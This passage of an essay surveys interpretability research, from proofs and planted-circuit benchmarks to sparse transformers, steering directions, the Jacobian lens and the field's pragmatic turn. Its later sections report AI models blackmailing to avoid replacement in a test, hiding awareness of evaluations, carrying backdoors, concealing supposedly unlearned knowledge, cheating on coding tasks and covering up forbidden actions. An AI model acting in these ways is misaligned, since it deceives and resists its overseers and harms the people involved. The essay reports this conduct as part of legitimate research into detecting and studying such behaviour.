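| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use how attention depends on size | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder treatment of attention | 2 million | 31.6% |

The figures are averages over the 151 models, and the calculations are rounded. The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. Across 102 ways of constructing a proof, shorter proofs generally guaranteed less. Among proofs that treated attention as depending only on size, the guarantee was better for models in which this was closer to true. So the guarantee reflects how faithful the explanation is as well as how short it is. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the approach for this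 reason, as a way to grade accuracy and simplicity together.

A proof also gives a principled answer to the triviality objection. If an explanation depends on a very complicated map, the proof has to include the map's calculations, and it will probably be no shorter than a proof that checks every input. Two different explanations might still shorten the proof equally, so a short proof doesn't guarantee that an explanation is the only one.

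Of these tests, only a proof derives a statement about behaviour from the weights, which is the strongest form of link. It covers every input in the stated range, including untested ones. But a guarantee of 95.3% doesn't identify the inputs in the remaining 4.7%, or even show that the model fails on any of them. A self-sufficient level would need a list of the exceptions, or a proof that has none.

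Researchers have since extended the method beyond attention. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gave an explanation and a formal proof for the MLP block of a modular-addition network, a part that earlier analyses had left largely unexplained. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies the need to write proofs by hand as the main obstacle to applying the method to larger models.

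AI systems may take over that labour, but the more basic difficulty of proving that small errors don't build up would remain. In the network Gross and colleagues studied, the attention calculation multiplies four matrices, and a simple approximation of the product has only a small error. When they approximated each matrix separately, they had to assume that the four small errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why errors in a real network don't build up, and a large language model has far more than four matrices in a row.

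## Do the methods succeed on systems built to have levels?

Researchers seldom know the correct description of how a trained network works, so they can't tell what a method has missed. They can instead test the method on a system whose levels are already known. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. A good method should have led them towards the description that engineering students learn, in which transistors form gates, gates form adders and registers, and these carry out instructions.

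### Three games on a simulated chip

Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 switching transistors are connected. Jonas and Kording used the resulting simulation to start up the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They could record the state of every transistor and wire, which no neuroscientist can do for a brain.

They then damaged one transistor at a time by holding it permanently on and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Damaging any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 each stopped two games, and 186 each stopped only one. Damaging any of the remaining 1,565 or so made no difference.

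The chip has no "Donkey Kong transistor", even if damaging a particular transistor stops only that game. Suppose a transistor helps an adder carry a 1 into its highest column, and holding it on makes that carry always 1. A game will fail only if, while starting up, it does a sum in which the carry should have been 0 and the wrong result matters. If Donkey Kong is the only one of the three games that does such a sum, the experiment links it to the transistor, although the transistor does the same job in every program. Testing a fourth game could change the label. Jonas and Kording think damaging transistors would have been more informative if they had controlled exactly which code the processor ran. Interpretability researchers can mislabel neurons in the same way if they switch them off on only a few chosen tasks.

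Another standard method in neuroscience is to plot how often a cell fires against some property of what the animal sees. Jonas and Kording counted how often each transistor switched on and compared the counts with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors showed a strong relationship. None of the five they illustrate directly sets the brightness, and the relationship probably arose because both quantities changed from one stage of the game to the next.

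Jonas and Kording learned somewhat more from the connections. In an earlier study, a clustering algorithm applied to the wiring around three registers picked out transistors that store a value in time with the clock, others that mostly act as inverters, and others that control the registers' access to shared wires. These are real roles, but a list of them doesn't explain how the processor adds two numbers. Jonas and Kording also looked for regions that influence each other, using Granger causality, which tests whether the past activity of one region improves predictions of another's. It correctly showed the registers influencing the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. But it missed the influence in the other direction in Pitfall, and in Donkey Kong it falsely showed communication between two parts of the instruction decoder that work independently.

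None of the analyses recovered the adders or the cycle of fetching and carrying out instructions. The levels were known to exist, so the failure is evidence only against the methods, or at least against what Jonas and Kording call their naive use.

### Would better interventions have helped?

Interpretability researchers can set any activation in a network to any value, but that access doesn't guarantee that their experiments will be less crude than Jonas and Kording's. Jonas and Kording had equally complete access to their simulated chip, and their experiments were crude because of the values they chose. Fixing a transistor in the on position shows what happens when it breaks, but not what it computes.

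Benster, in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, describes a better experiment, in which a researcher controls a part's inputs and reads its outputs. Four combinations of inputs are enough to identify a NAND gate. Once the gates are known, the researcher could test small groups of them, such as an adder, and finally use the wiring diagram to put the modules together. Interchange interventions in neural networks are closer to this than to damaging transistors, because they insert a value that the network uses. Both kinds of experiment require the researcher to know, or guess, where a part begins and ends. Jonas and Kording similarly say they could have searched for adders if they had known that processors have them. Benster notes that nobody knows whether the brain has a hierarchy of modules.

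Studies of artificial networks confirm that complete access isn't enough. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) reviews several in which the tuning of single units mattered far less to a network's performance than its prominence in neuroscience would suggest. In some, strongly selective units were associated with worse performance. Another study found that a popular method for comparing how two networks represent the same inputs was sensitive to properties unrelated to the networks' function. Analysing how the networks' activity changed over time gave more consistent results. Most of these studies tested methods that observe a network without altering it, so they don't show how well careful interventions would work.

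*Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, an essay by a neuroscientist, argues that a processor is a misleading test. Engineers designed each of its levels to hide the details of the others, so there is little reason to expect one transistor's activity to reflect what is happening in a game. Training, by contrast, adjusts all of a neural network's weights together to improve the final output, and the network's internal parts can come to track things in the outside world. This would explain why researchers find neurons that represent Colorado in language models but no transistors that represent Donkey Kong in a processor.

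The essay's argument, if right, is only partly encouraging for anyone hoping to find levels in networks. The boundary that makes transistors hard to relate to games also lets a programmer ignore the transistors. A network whose neurons relate directly to topics in the text may be easier to label because it has no such boundary.

### Compiling a program into a transformer

A fairer test uses a transformer whose algorithm is known. Tracr, a compiler from Google DeepMind, turns programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose instructions correspond to parts of a transformer. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) illustrate the compiler in *Tracr* with a program that calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". For "xacx", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

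The compiler works in six steps:

1. It draws a graph of the operations in the program.
2. It lists the values that each operation could produce.
3. It translates each operation separately, into an MLP block or an attention head.
4. It assigns these pieces to network layers, so that each runs after the ones it depends on.
5. It gives every variable its own directions in the residual stream, at right angles to all the others.
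6. It writes out the weights.

In the example, the residual stream holds 14 numbers, of which 12 represent the input. One MLP block sets the thirteenth number to 1 wherever the token is "x". An attention head then averages that number over all positions so far and writes the result to the fourteenth. Anyone can check a proposed explanation of this network against the program.

Compiled networks differ from trained ones, however, in that most of their weights are zero and none of their features share directions. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions. They kept the compiled weights fixed and trained only the compression matrix, both to produce correct outputs and to match the original network after every layer. In the example, the residual stream could shrink from 14 dimensions to 6 with almost no loss of accuracy.

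The result was less clear-cut for a program that sorts numbers. The squeezed network sorted almost perfectly, but its layers' outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the original compiled network. The original used a separate dimension for each position a number could move to, whereas the squeezed network seems to have represented the position by the size of a single value. Both networks work out where each number belongs and then move it there, so the program arguably still describes the steps correctly. But it no longer describes the activations exactly, even though training explicitly rewarded matching the original's layer outputs.

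### Planting a circuit by training

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) instead use a compiled network as a teacher. They assign each of its parts to a part of a new transformer, then train the transformer to meet three requirements. It must give the right answers. Its output must match the teacher's when they swap a value from another input into matching parts of both networks. Its output must also stay the same when they swap a value into a part that has no assigned role.

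Without that last requirement, training can leave some of the computation outside the planted circuit. A network meant to compute 3x + 2 in one part could also use two other parts to get the right answer, and swaps in the assigned part alone might never reveal this. Gupta and colleagues found that networks trained without the requirement did rely on parts outside the circuit.

The benchmark, InterpBench, has 86 networks. The circuits for 85 of them came from compiled programs. The other circuit is a simplified version of one that researchers had found in GPT-2, which picks the right name in sentences like the one about Juana, Kristi and the mango. Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 networks in their main comparison until they passed every swap test on held-out data. The weights look much more like an ordinary network's than Tracr's do. The circuits may still not describe the networks entirely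 accurately, since setting parts outside the circuits to zero sometimes changed the output. Gupta and colleagues mention this possibility but add that many researchers consider zeroing an unreliable test.

The circuits in InterpBench's networks are known, so the benchmark can be used to compare methods that find circuits automatically. ACDC removes connections whose absence hardly changes the network's output. Subnetwork probing trains a mask that switches off parts of the network while preserving the behaviour being studied. Earlier comparisons on circuits that people had found by hand hadn't shown which method was better, but ACDC was clearly better on InterpBench.

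That ranking may partly reflect how the circuits were planted. Subnetwork probing depends on gradients, which measure how much the output responds to a tiny change, and the gradients in these networks were very small. Gupta and colleagues suspect this is because the networks were trained to pass every swap test. They call the benchmark a worst-case analysis because, they argue, a method that fails on such simple networks won't succeed on a large language model. But a method that fails because of unusually small gradients might still work on a model trained in the ordinary way.

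### How much of a planted circuit do the methods recover?

In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (August 2026), Tan, Maynard and colleagues reran these methods on 16 networks with planted circuits and added two of their own. One is a graph neural network trained on networks with known circuits to predict the circuits of others.

The usual score is the AUROC, which is roughly the chance that a randomly chosen real connection ranks above one that isn't in the circuit. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The graph neural network had a median score of 0.946. But real connections are typically only 5.7% of the total, so even a ranking that scores well can put many false ones near the top. Tan and colleagues therefore limited each method to as many connections as the true circuit has. The graph network's median precision, the share of its chosen connections that were real, was then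 0.534. Its median recall, the share of real connections that it found, was 0.462. In a network with 262 connections, of which 15 are real, that would mean finding about 7 of them and choosing about 6 false ones. ACDC did better on both measures, despite a slightly lower AUROC.

One reason for the errors is that most methods give each connection a single score, while the effect of removing one connection can depend on whether another is still there. Tan and colleagues define the interaction between connections 1 and 2 as

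I = δ₁₂ − δ₁ − δ₂

where δ₁ and δ₂ are the changes in the output when each is removed alone, and δ₁₂ is the change when both are removed. If two connections carry the same information, removing either might change nothing while removing both lowers the right answer's score by 4. The interaction is then −4, and a method that tests connections one at a time could discard both.

The comparison also shows that a circuit can preserve behaviour well without matching the true circuit. Subnetwork probing produced circuits that preserved behaviour better than those from the graph network, but it was no better at identifying the real connections. Researchers would find this hard to detect in an ordinary language model, where they can usually measure only the behaviour.

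The benchmark is also less varied than its size suggests. Tan and colleagues set aside 48 of InterpBench's networks because they had the same circuits as 8 others. When they tried to plant 30 more programs, one took too long to compile and 21 of the trained networks failed to reproduce their program's behaviour on new inputs, which left 8.

Other benchmarks include language models trained in the ordinary way. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) compares methods on four tasks and five models. Methods that estimate each component's effect and methods that train masks were best at locating circuits. Distributed alignment search was best at locating an algorithm's variables, while features from sparse autoencoders were no better than the model's own neurons. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a competition on the same benchmark, combining several methods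 improved the circuits, as did filtering out components whose effects were unstable. The large gains in locating variables came from methods with nonlinear components. These gains are harder to interpret because a flexible enough map can find an algorithm's variables even in a network with random weights.

Nobody knows the true circuits of these models, so a high score shows only that interventions had the expected effects. Researchers do have an accepted answer for the circuit that chooses between names in GPT-2, but *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that different combinations of method and measure found different sets of attention heads, and that none recovered the whole circuit. The accepted answer is itself a human reconstruction and may be wrong in places.

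Success on planted circuits may not carry over to language models, for several reasons. The networks are tiny, and each runs one algorithm, whereas a language model runs a great many that may share the same neurons. The planted circuits consist of whole attention heads and MLP blocks, so they don't test whether a method can find the right features. People also wrote the programs, so the answers are all of a kind that people find natural. Lindsay sees this as a reason to prefer trained networks for testing, because someone who knows the answer can unintentionally steer a method towards it, and finding a mechanism nobody expected and then confirming it by experiment would be more impressive. Lindner and colleagues regard tests on compiled networks as a "minimum bar" rather than full validation.

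### Training with almost all the weights at zero

Researchers can change the training so that simple circuits are more likely to form, instead of specifying a circuit themselves. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code while keeping nearly every weight at zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number they kept, leaving about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections can't spread a concept over many others.

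They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible continuations. One task was to choose a single or double quotation mark to match the one that opened a piece of text. Another was to choose whether to close a list with one bracket or two. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of units, called a circuit, that could still perform the task when every other unit was frozen at its average activation. The sparse model's circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as those found the same way in an ordinary dense model that predicted code equally well overall. Removing only the circuit from a sparse model severely damaged its performance on the task.

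The circuit for quotation marks has 9 connections. One neuron in the earliest MLP block is active for either kind of mark, and a second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where it determines which mark to write. The main parts of this circuit have only 41 connections to the whole network, so the researchers are optimistic that someone could have found it without starting from the task.

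The bracket circuit's algorithm can be used to predict when the model will make mistakes. The model marks every opening bracket with a positive number, averages these numbers over the text so far, and closes two brackets if the average is high enough. If each mark is 1, a nested list with two opening brackets in 10 tokens gives an average of 0.2, and a flat list with one gives 0.1. But a nested list with two in 40 tokens gives only 0.05, so the model should mistake it for a flat one. Gao and colleagues found that the full model made this mistake on long lists. They could also cause the opposite mistake by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list. A person who knew only the algorithm could have predicted both failures, which is what a self-sufficient level requires, but researchers have seldom been able to make such predictions for a language model.

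Lengthening the lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. This suggests that these models count brackets in a similar way, although a different method could have the same weakness.

These are favourable examples. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. In the bracket circuit, the six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and the parts left out of the explanation have another 1,217. More complex tasks still involved units with several functions.

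A sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as a dense model of the same ability. At a fixed size, removing more weights makes the circuits simpler but the model less capable. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both simplicity and capability, but Gao and colleagues had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones.

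They therefore also tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They took a trained dense model and trained a sparse one to match it at every stage, along with maps, called bridges, that translate activations in both directions. When they changed the sparse model's record of the quotation mark from double to single and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to write a single mark. A second experiment, about whether a line of code should end in a colon, worked less well. These are early results on a four-layer model, but they suggest that sparse models could be useful without being competitive with dense ones.

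A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. This strengthens the bottom level, but one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each, so explaining individual weights does not yet explain the model.

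Earlier researchers had tried other constraints. In 2021 Wong and colleagues made only a network's final layer sparse. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues changed the activation function so that fewer neurons would be active at once, and in 2023 Friedman and colleagues trained transformers that can be read as RASP-like programs. Only the last method guarantees a description at a higher level than the network's parts. Training with sparse weights encourages small circuits, but it doesn't reward the network for combining them into larger modules or for keeping those modules separate.

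### What does a failed search show?

How much a failed search counts against the existence of levels depends on how often the method finds levels that are there. Let p be the probability, before the search, that a network has the levels in question, and let s be the chance that the method would find them if it does. If the method never reports levels that don't exist, then after a failed search the probability is

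p(1 − s) / (1 − ps)

When a method finds no levels, someone who had put the chance that they exist at 50% should lower it to about 9% if the method detects existing levels nine times out of ten, but only to about 47% if it detects them one time in ten. The processor experiment suggests that the detection rate was close to zero for the methods Jonas and Kording tried. Benchmarks with planted circuits give better figures for small networks. Nobody has a good estimate for large language models, so failures there are weak evidence against levels.

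The sparse models provide a different kind of evidence, because Gao and colleagues applied the same search to two models that were equally good at predicting code. The search was no weaker on the dense model, so the sixteenfold difference in circuit size reflects how the two networks are organised. The dense model's neurons and channels separate less neatly into small circuits, though it could still have compact circuits along other directions, which this search would miss. If the dense models do count brackets by averaging, as their mistakes suggest, a short algorithm can describe a network even when its circuits are large and tangled.

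## Can the top levels be studied on their own?

Psychologists studied the mind before anyone had a complete account of the brain. The first cognitive scientists wrote programs that solved problems the way people seemed to (Keller and Eisenmann, *Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026). They thought neuroscience was premature until someone knew which algorithms the neurons carry out. Some interpretability researchers now similarly start from something a whole model does, such as lying or planning a rhyme, and look for a pattern in the activations that goes with it, without first identifying the neurons or circuits responsible.

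### A direction for honesty

Andy Zou and colleagues named this approach representation engineering in 2023. To find a direction for honesty, they gave a model the same statements under two instructions, one to act as an honest person and one to act as an untruthful person, and compared the activations. The simplest way to make the comparison is to subtract one average from the other:

v = average(h when honest) − average(h when dishonest)

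where h is the residual stream at a chosen network layer. Zou and colleagues used a slightly more elaborate calculation, which finds the main direction in which the paired activations differ. A researcher can then read the trait from a new activation by taking the dot product v · h, or steer the model by replacing h with h + αv. A positive α should make the model more honest and a negative one less so.

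The direction contains everything that differs between the two sets of examples, including differences unrelated to honesty. Suppose h has only two numbers, the first tracking honesty and the second politeness, and the honest examples happened to be more polite. If the honest average is (3, 2) and the dishonest average is (1, 1), then v = (2, 1). A typical honest answer scores 8 and a typical dishonest one scores 3. But an extremely polite dishonest answer, at (1, 6), also scores 8.

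In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues automated the method to produce what they call persona vectors. A researcher supplies the name of a trait and a short description, and a language model writes the contrasting instructions and a set of questions. A second model scores how strongly each answer shows the trait, and the direction is the difference between the average activations of answers that show it and answers that don't. They concentrated on evil, sycophancy and the tendency to make things up. When they trained models further on flawed data, the shift along each direction correlated with the change in the trait, with coefficients between 0.76 and 0.97. They also used the directions to flag training data likely to cause such a shift.

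### Emotions and characters

In April 2026, Anthropic researchers applied a similar method to emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions and computed a direction for each emotion. In one test, the model worked as an email assistant, learned that the company was about to replace it, and discovered an affair it could use for blackmail. Adding the desperation direction made blackmail more common, and adding the calm direction made it less common. This is evidence that the model uses a representation of desperation, but it doesn't show that the model feels anything.

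Other researchers have looked for a direction that describes the whole character a model is playing. In January 2026 Christina Lu and colleagues had three open models play 275 roles. The models' activations differed mainly in how close each role was to the usual helpful assistant. In long conversations about a user's emotional troubles or the model's own nature, the models drifted away from the assistant end of this direction and became more likely to give harmful answers as they did.

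Anthropic's persona selection model, also from 2026, is a theory of where that character comes from. In this theory, a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and later training mostly selects and refines one of them. This could explain why teaching a model to cheat on programming tasks sometimes makes it behave badly in unrelated ways, since cheating is evidence about what kind of character the model should play. The theory also implies that the bad behaviour should spread less if the training instructions permit the cheating, because following instructions isn't a sign of bad character. Anthropic had already observed this in 2025, so the result supports the theory less than a successful new prediction would. Still, the theory makes claims about behaviour without referring to neurons, as a theory at a self-sufficient level would.

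### The Jacobian lens

Researchers who contrast prompts can find only the traits they thought to look for. In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which describes the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a method that finds a direction for every token in a model's vocabulary.

Suppose a researcher slightly changes the residual stream at network layer ℓ and position t. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final-layer vectors at that position and every later one. For a small enough change, the effect is linear, and a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, describes it. On a single prompt, this matrix mixes what the activation usually makes the model say with how the model happens to be using it there. Gurnee and colleagues therefore average the matrix over positions and over a thousand prompts:

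J = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for all t′ ≥ t

They then multiply an activation by J, apply the model's usual rescaling, and use the model's own final matrix W to turn the result into a score for each token:

scores = W · rescale(J h)

The top-scoring tokens are those that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later. Each row of WJ is the direction for one token. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J, which amounts to assuming that every layer uses the same coordinates. The logit lens works well in late layers but gives mostly unreadable results in earlier ones.

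One test prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens showed "spider", a word in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues then swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations. If an activation contains 3 units of the spider direction and 0.5 of the ant direction, the swap is

h′ = h − 2.5 v(spider) + 2.5 v(ant)

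and everything outside those two directions stays the same. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

The lens can also show several steps in order. When Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49, the lens's top-ranked number was 21 about 71% of the way through the network, 42 a little later, and 49 only in the final layers. Patching confirmed that the values mattered at roughly those depths. In a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "night", the lens showed "fight" before the model had written the second line. Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the planned rhyme had influenced the word before it.

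### A small set of shared representations

Gurnee and colleagues compare these representations to the global workspace, a concept from a neuroscience theory. According to the theory, many specialised processes in the brain run separately, and a small shared store makes selected information available to all of them. People can report what is in the store and reason with it. The researchers looked for the same functions in language models and took no position on whether the models have experiences.

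They define the J-space as all the vectors that can be made by adding positive amounts of a few token directions, usually no more than 25. It never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in a model's activations. To find out whether this small part has a special role, they first built representations of concepts without using the lens. For each concept, they recorded the activation just before the model answered "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split the result into a part inside the J-space, which had only 6 to 7% of the variance, and a remainder.

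In the reporting test, the model had to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and name it. The researchers swapped that item for another, using either of the two parts of its representation, scaled to the same size. They ran a similar experiment on two-step questions, like the one about the spider, averaging activations over other prompts that implied the same unstated concept.

| Test | Token directions | Part inside the J-space | Part outside it |
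|---|---|---|---|
| New item among the model's five likeliest answers | 88% | 59% | 5% |
| New answer to a two-step question ranked first | 60% | 61% | 28% |

The part outside the J-space seems to have worked mostly by putting the concept back into the J-space in later layers. When the researchers held the relevant token directions at their original values, its success rate on the two-step questions fell from 28% to 6%.

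Models also have some control over what enters the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. The model copied the sentence, and the lens showed "orange". Telling the model to ignore a concept made the concept appear less than telling it to think about the concept, but more than giving no instruction. Similarly, people told not to think of a white bear tend to think of one.

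If the J-space is a shared store, different processes should be able to use the same item in it. The researchers tested this by swapping "France" for "China" in prompts about a country's capital, language and continent, and all the answers changed accordingly. Across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the new answer ranked first in 76, or in 101 when they doubled the swap's strength. The swap worked best for countries and badly for number words. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or the directions for number words don't match the way it represents them.

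When researchers removed the strongest token directions at every position, models still wrote fluently and understood their input but had trouble with more complex reasoning. So someone interested in a model's deliberate reasoning might be able to ignore most of what it computes.

The theory also suggested a new way to train models. If a model reasons with representations of things it might say, changing what it would say if asked should change how it reasons when nobody asks. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. It then behaved better in the same situations when it wasn't interrupted, although they hadn't trained that behaviour directly. Words such as "honest" appeared in its J-space, and removing them undid most of the improvement. This is perhaps the best evidence so far that a description at this level can predict something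 new.

Some of the other results follow from the method, which selects directions by their effect on the model's output, so it is unsurprising that they affect its reports. The reasoning results are more informative. The researchers also calculated the directions from general text and did not adjust them to make the swaps succeed, which avoids one of the main problems with distributed alignment search. A direction for "spider" might still contain some of the direction for "8", so that swapping it would change the answer directly. But this is unlikely to explain the result, because swaps of the intermediate concept worked only at earlier depths than swaps of the answer, by a median of about 17% of the network.

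*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested, agrees that the lens finds something significant and notes that the workspace hypothesis made useful predictions. It also warns that explanations fitted to results afterwards are easy to over-interpret. The lens is still imprecise. It has no direction for a concept that takes more than one token, although extensions can handle some of these, and its results are mostly noise in the first third of the network. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that some positions in the text add enough noise to corrupt the average. An improved version, the J++ lens, groups similar activations, calculates a separate matrix for each group, and largely discards the groups that give poor results. It identified the steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

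### From words to beliefs

A list of words doesn't fully specify a thought. If the lens shows "spider", "ant" and "bit", we don't know which animal bit the other. If it shows "bug" while a model is working on code, the model may have noticed a bug or be planning to add one. The philosopher David Chalmers argued in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that researchers should aim to identify a system's attitudes to whole propositions. An attitude is a state such as believing, wanting or considering likely, and a proposition is what the attitude is about, for example that the code has a bug.

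Chalmers calls the main challenge thought logging, which means building a system that records all of an AI system's important attitudes as they change, such as "goal: pass the tests" and "belief: nobody will read this file". The attitudes don't have to be beliefs and desires in the full human sense, as long as they play a similar role. Existing methods each supply only part of this. A probe can test only propositions that someone has already chosen, sparse autoencoders don't show how concepts combine into a proposition, and a model's written reasoning may not match what happens inside it.

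Natural language autoencoders are a step towards such a log, because they describe activations in sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the model under study. One learns to turn an activation into a text description, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model had recognised that it was being tested without saying so, and the researchers checked these cases with other methods.

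Those checks are essential because nothing in the training explicitly rewards true descriptions. A false sentence is useful to the second copy if it reliably goes with a certain activation. The critical essay *the pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that the describing model can invent thoughts the original never had, and that nobody can trace which part of the activation led to a given sentence. Sentences are harder to check against the level below than directions are, though they are much easier to read.

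### Two teams change course

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from complete reverse engineering and turned to problems with measurable results. Its favourite example of the new approach came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had misbehaved 0% of the time in Anthropic's existing tests because it had become good at recognising tests. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the rate rose to about 8% when Anthropic researchers subtracted a direction for being tested. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Neel Nanda, a member of the DeepMind team, writes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that one prompt told the model it was in a test and the other told it that it was talking to a real user. Sparse autoencoders, which researchers had spent years working on, did no better than this method.

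The team was motivated partly by disappointment. The errors in learned dictionaries showed no sign of going away, and networks often compensated when a researcher disabled a part. Models had also begun to write long chains of reasoning and use tools over many steps, which made their behaviour harder to explain. But the team also saw new opportunities, because models could now do things that earlier ones were too weak to do, such as recognising when they were being tested.

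The team now judges methods by proxy tasks, which are measurable problems that stand in for a larger goal. In one task, some researchers train a hidden goal into a model and others try to discover it. The team regards reverse engineering as one of several approaches that might succeed, and says people should judge it by the same kind of results. Nanda had already become more pessimistic about the original aim. Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, summarised the view by saying that the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead".

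Anthropic's team turned more gradually towards near-term safety work and more abstract descriptions of models, over the year before its announcement on December 3, 2026. Lindsey expects the safety research to have an effect immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason for the change is that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may catch fewer problems as models do more of their thinking internally. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is that Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was thinking when it did this, and they need an answer long before anyone can explain the whole model.

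Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on weight-sparse transformers, made the case for complete understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a few days after the DeepMind announcement. Gao compares less ambitious methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each value gives a little information, but together they can mislead. A proper debugger shows at once which assumptions were wrong. This matters most when two explanations predict the same outward behaviour, such as that a model is well-intentioned or that it is only pretending to be. Gao also argues that future AI systems may differ greatly from current models, and that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working.

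The AI researcher Richard Ngo, replying to the DeepMind post, objected to the way the team chooses problems. He argued that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world, and would have achieved less if they had considered only plans likely to succeed within ten years. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* makes the related complaint that if interpretability methods have to beat simpler ones on measured tasks, the research that survives may not be the research that produced understanding. Cammarata also remains optimistic about understanding networks from their own neurons.

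The example of the tests partly supports both sides. Subtracting a single crude direction revealed a serious problem that the usual tests had missed, without any circuit analysis. But the DeepMind team acknowledges that it is hard to tell whether such steering removes only the model's awareness of a test or also affects its behaviour in other ways. The 8% figure would be too high if subtracting the direction also made the model somewhat more reckless, and too low if the model still recognised some of the tests. To learn what else the direction affects, researchers would have to look at the parts of the model that use it.

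### Tracing a change down to neurons

Every direction in the residual stream has a limited link to the level below, because it is a pattern of activations that researchers can measure and change. But steering alters a whole layer's signal at once and doesn't identify which neurons normally produce the pattern or which components respond to it.

There has been some progress on both. Gurnee and colleagues found that token directions align more widely with the weights before and after them than other directions do, as one would expect if many circuits write to and read from the J-space. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether the feature will steer the model's behaviour. If that holds generally, researchers could use the lower level to predict which directions are useful.

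The clearest link so far comes from finetuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples. A finetuned model has the same neurons as its base model, so researchers can compare each neuron before and after finetuning. Shone and Dunlap did this in November 2026 for open models that people had deliberately given unusual behaviour. Some had backdoors, which changed their behaviour when a trigger appeared in the text. Others had become broadly misaligned after narrow training, or had picked up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated outputs.

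The comparison identified neurons responsible for the new behaviour and showed that finetuning reused functions these neurons already had from the original training. Shone and Dunlap also used the changes in the weights to help auditors find hidden behaviour. Researchers can therefore link a description such as "this model has become malicious" to particular neurons with known roles. The result fits the persona selection model, which implies that later training draws on characters the network has already learned. It isn't a direct test of that theory, because a neuron that adds hostile words is much simpler than a character.

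These models may be unusually easy to study. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that narrow finetuning biases a model's activations so strongly that simple tools can reveal what the training was about. They suspect that the models have fitted their small training sets too closely. Mixing ordinary training text into the finetuning data largely removed the bias. They therefore warn that narrowly finetuned models may be poor substitutes for models with broader finetuning, such as the training that turns a base model into a chatbot. A link may be much harder to trace in a commercial model than in one with a single artificial quirk.

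### When a label fails to predict behaviour

Shone and Dunlap also studied unlearning, in which developers train a model to forget dangerous knowledge. With most of the methods they tested, the models seemed to still have the knowledge but hide it, even though their worse scores on a set of cybersecurity questions made "the model has forgotten" look like a fair description. The methods whose effects carried over to new questions seemed to work like backdoors. This matters because someone might find a way to recover hidden knowledge, and people who think the model has forgotten it would miss that risk. In this case, studying neurons helped to show what was wrong with the top-level description.

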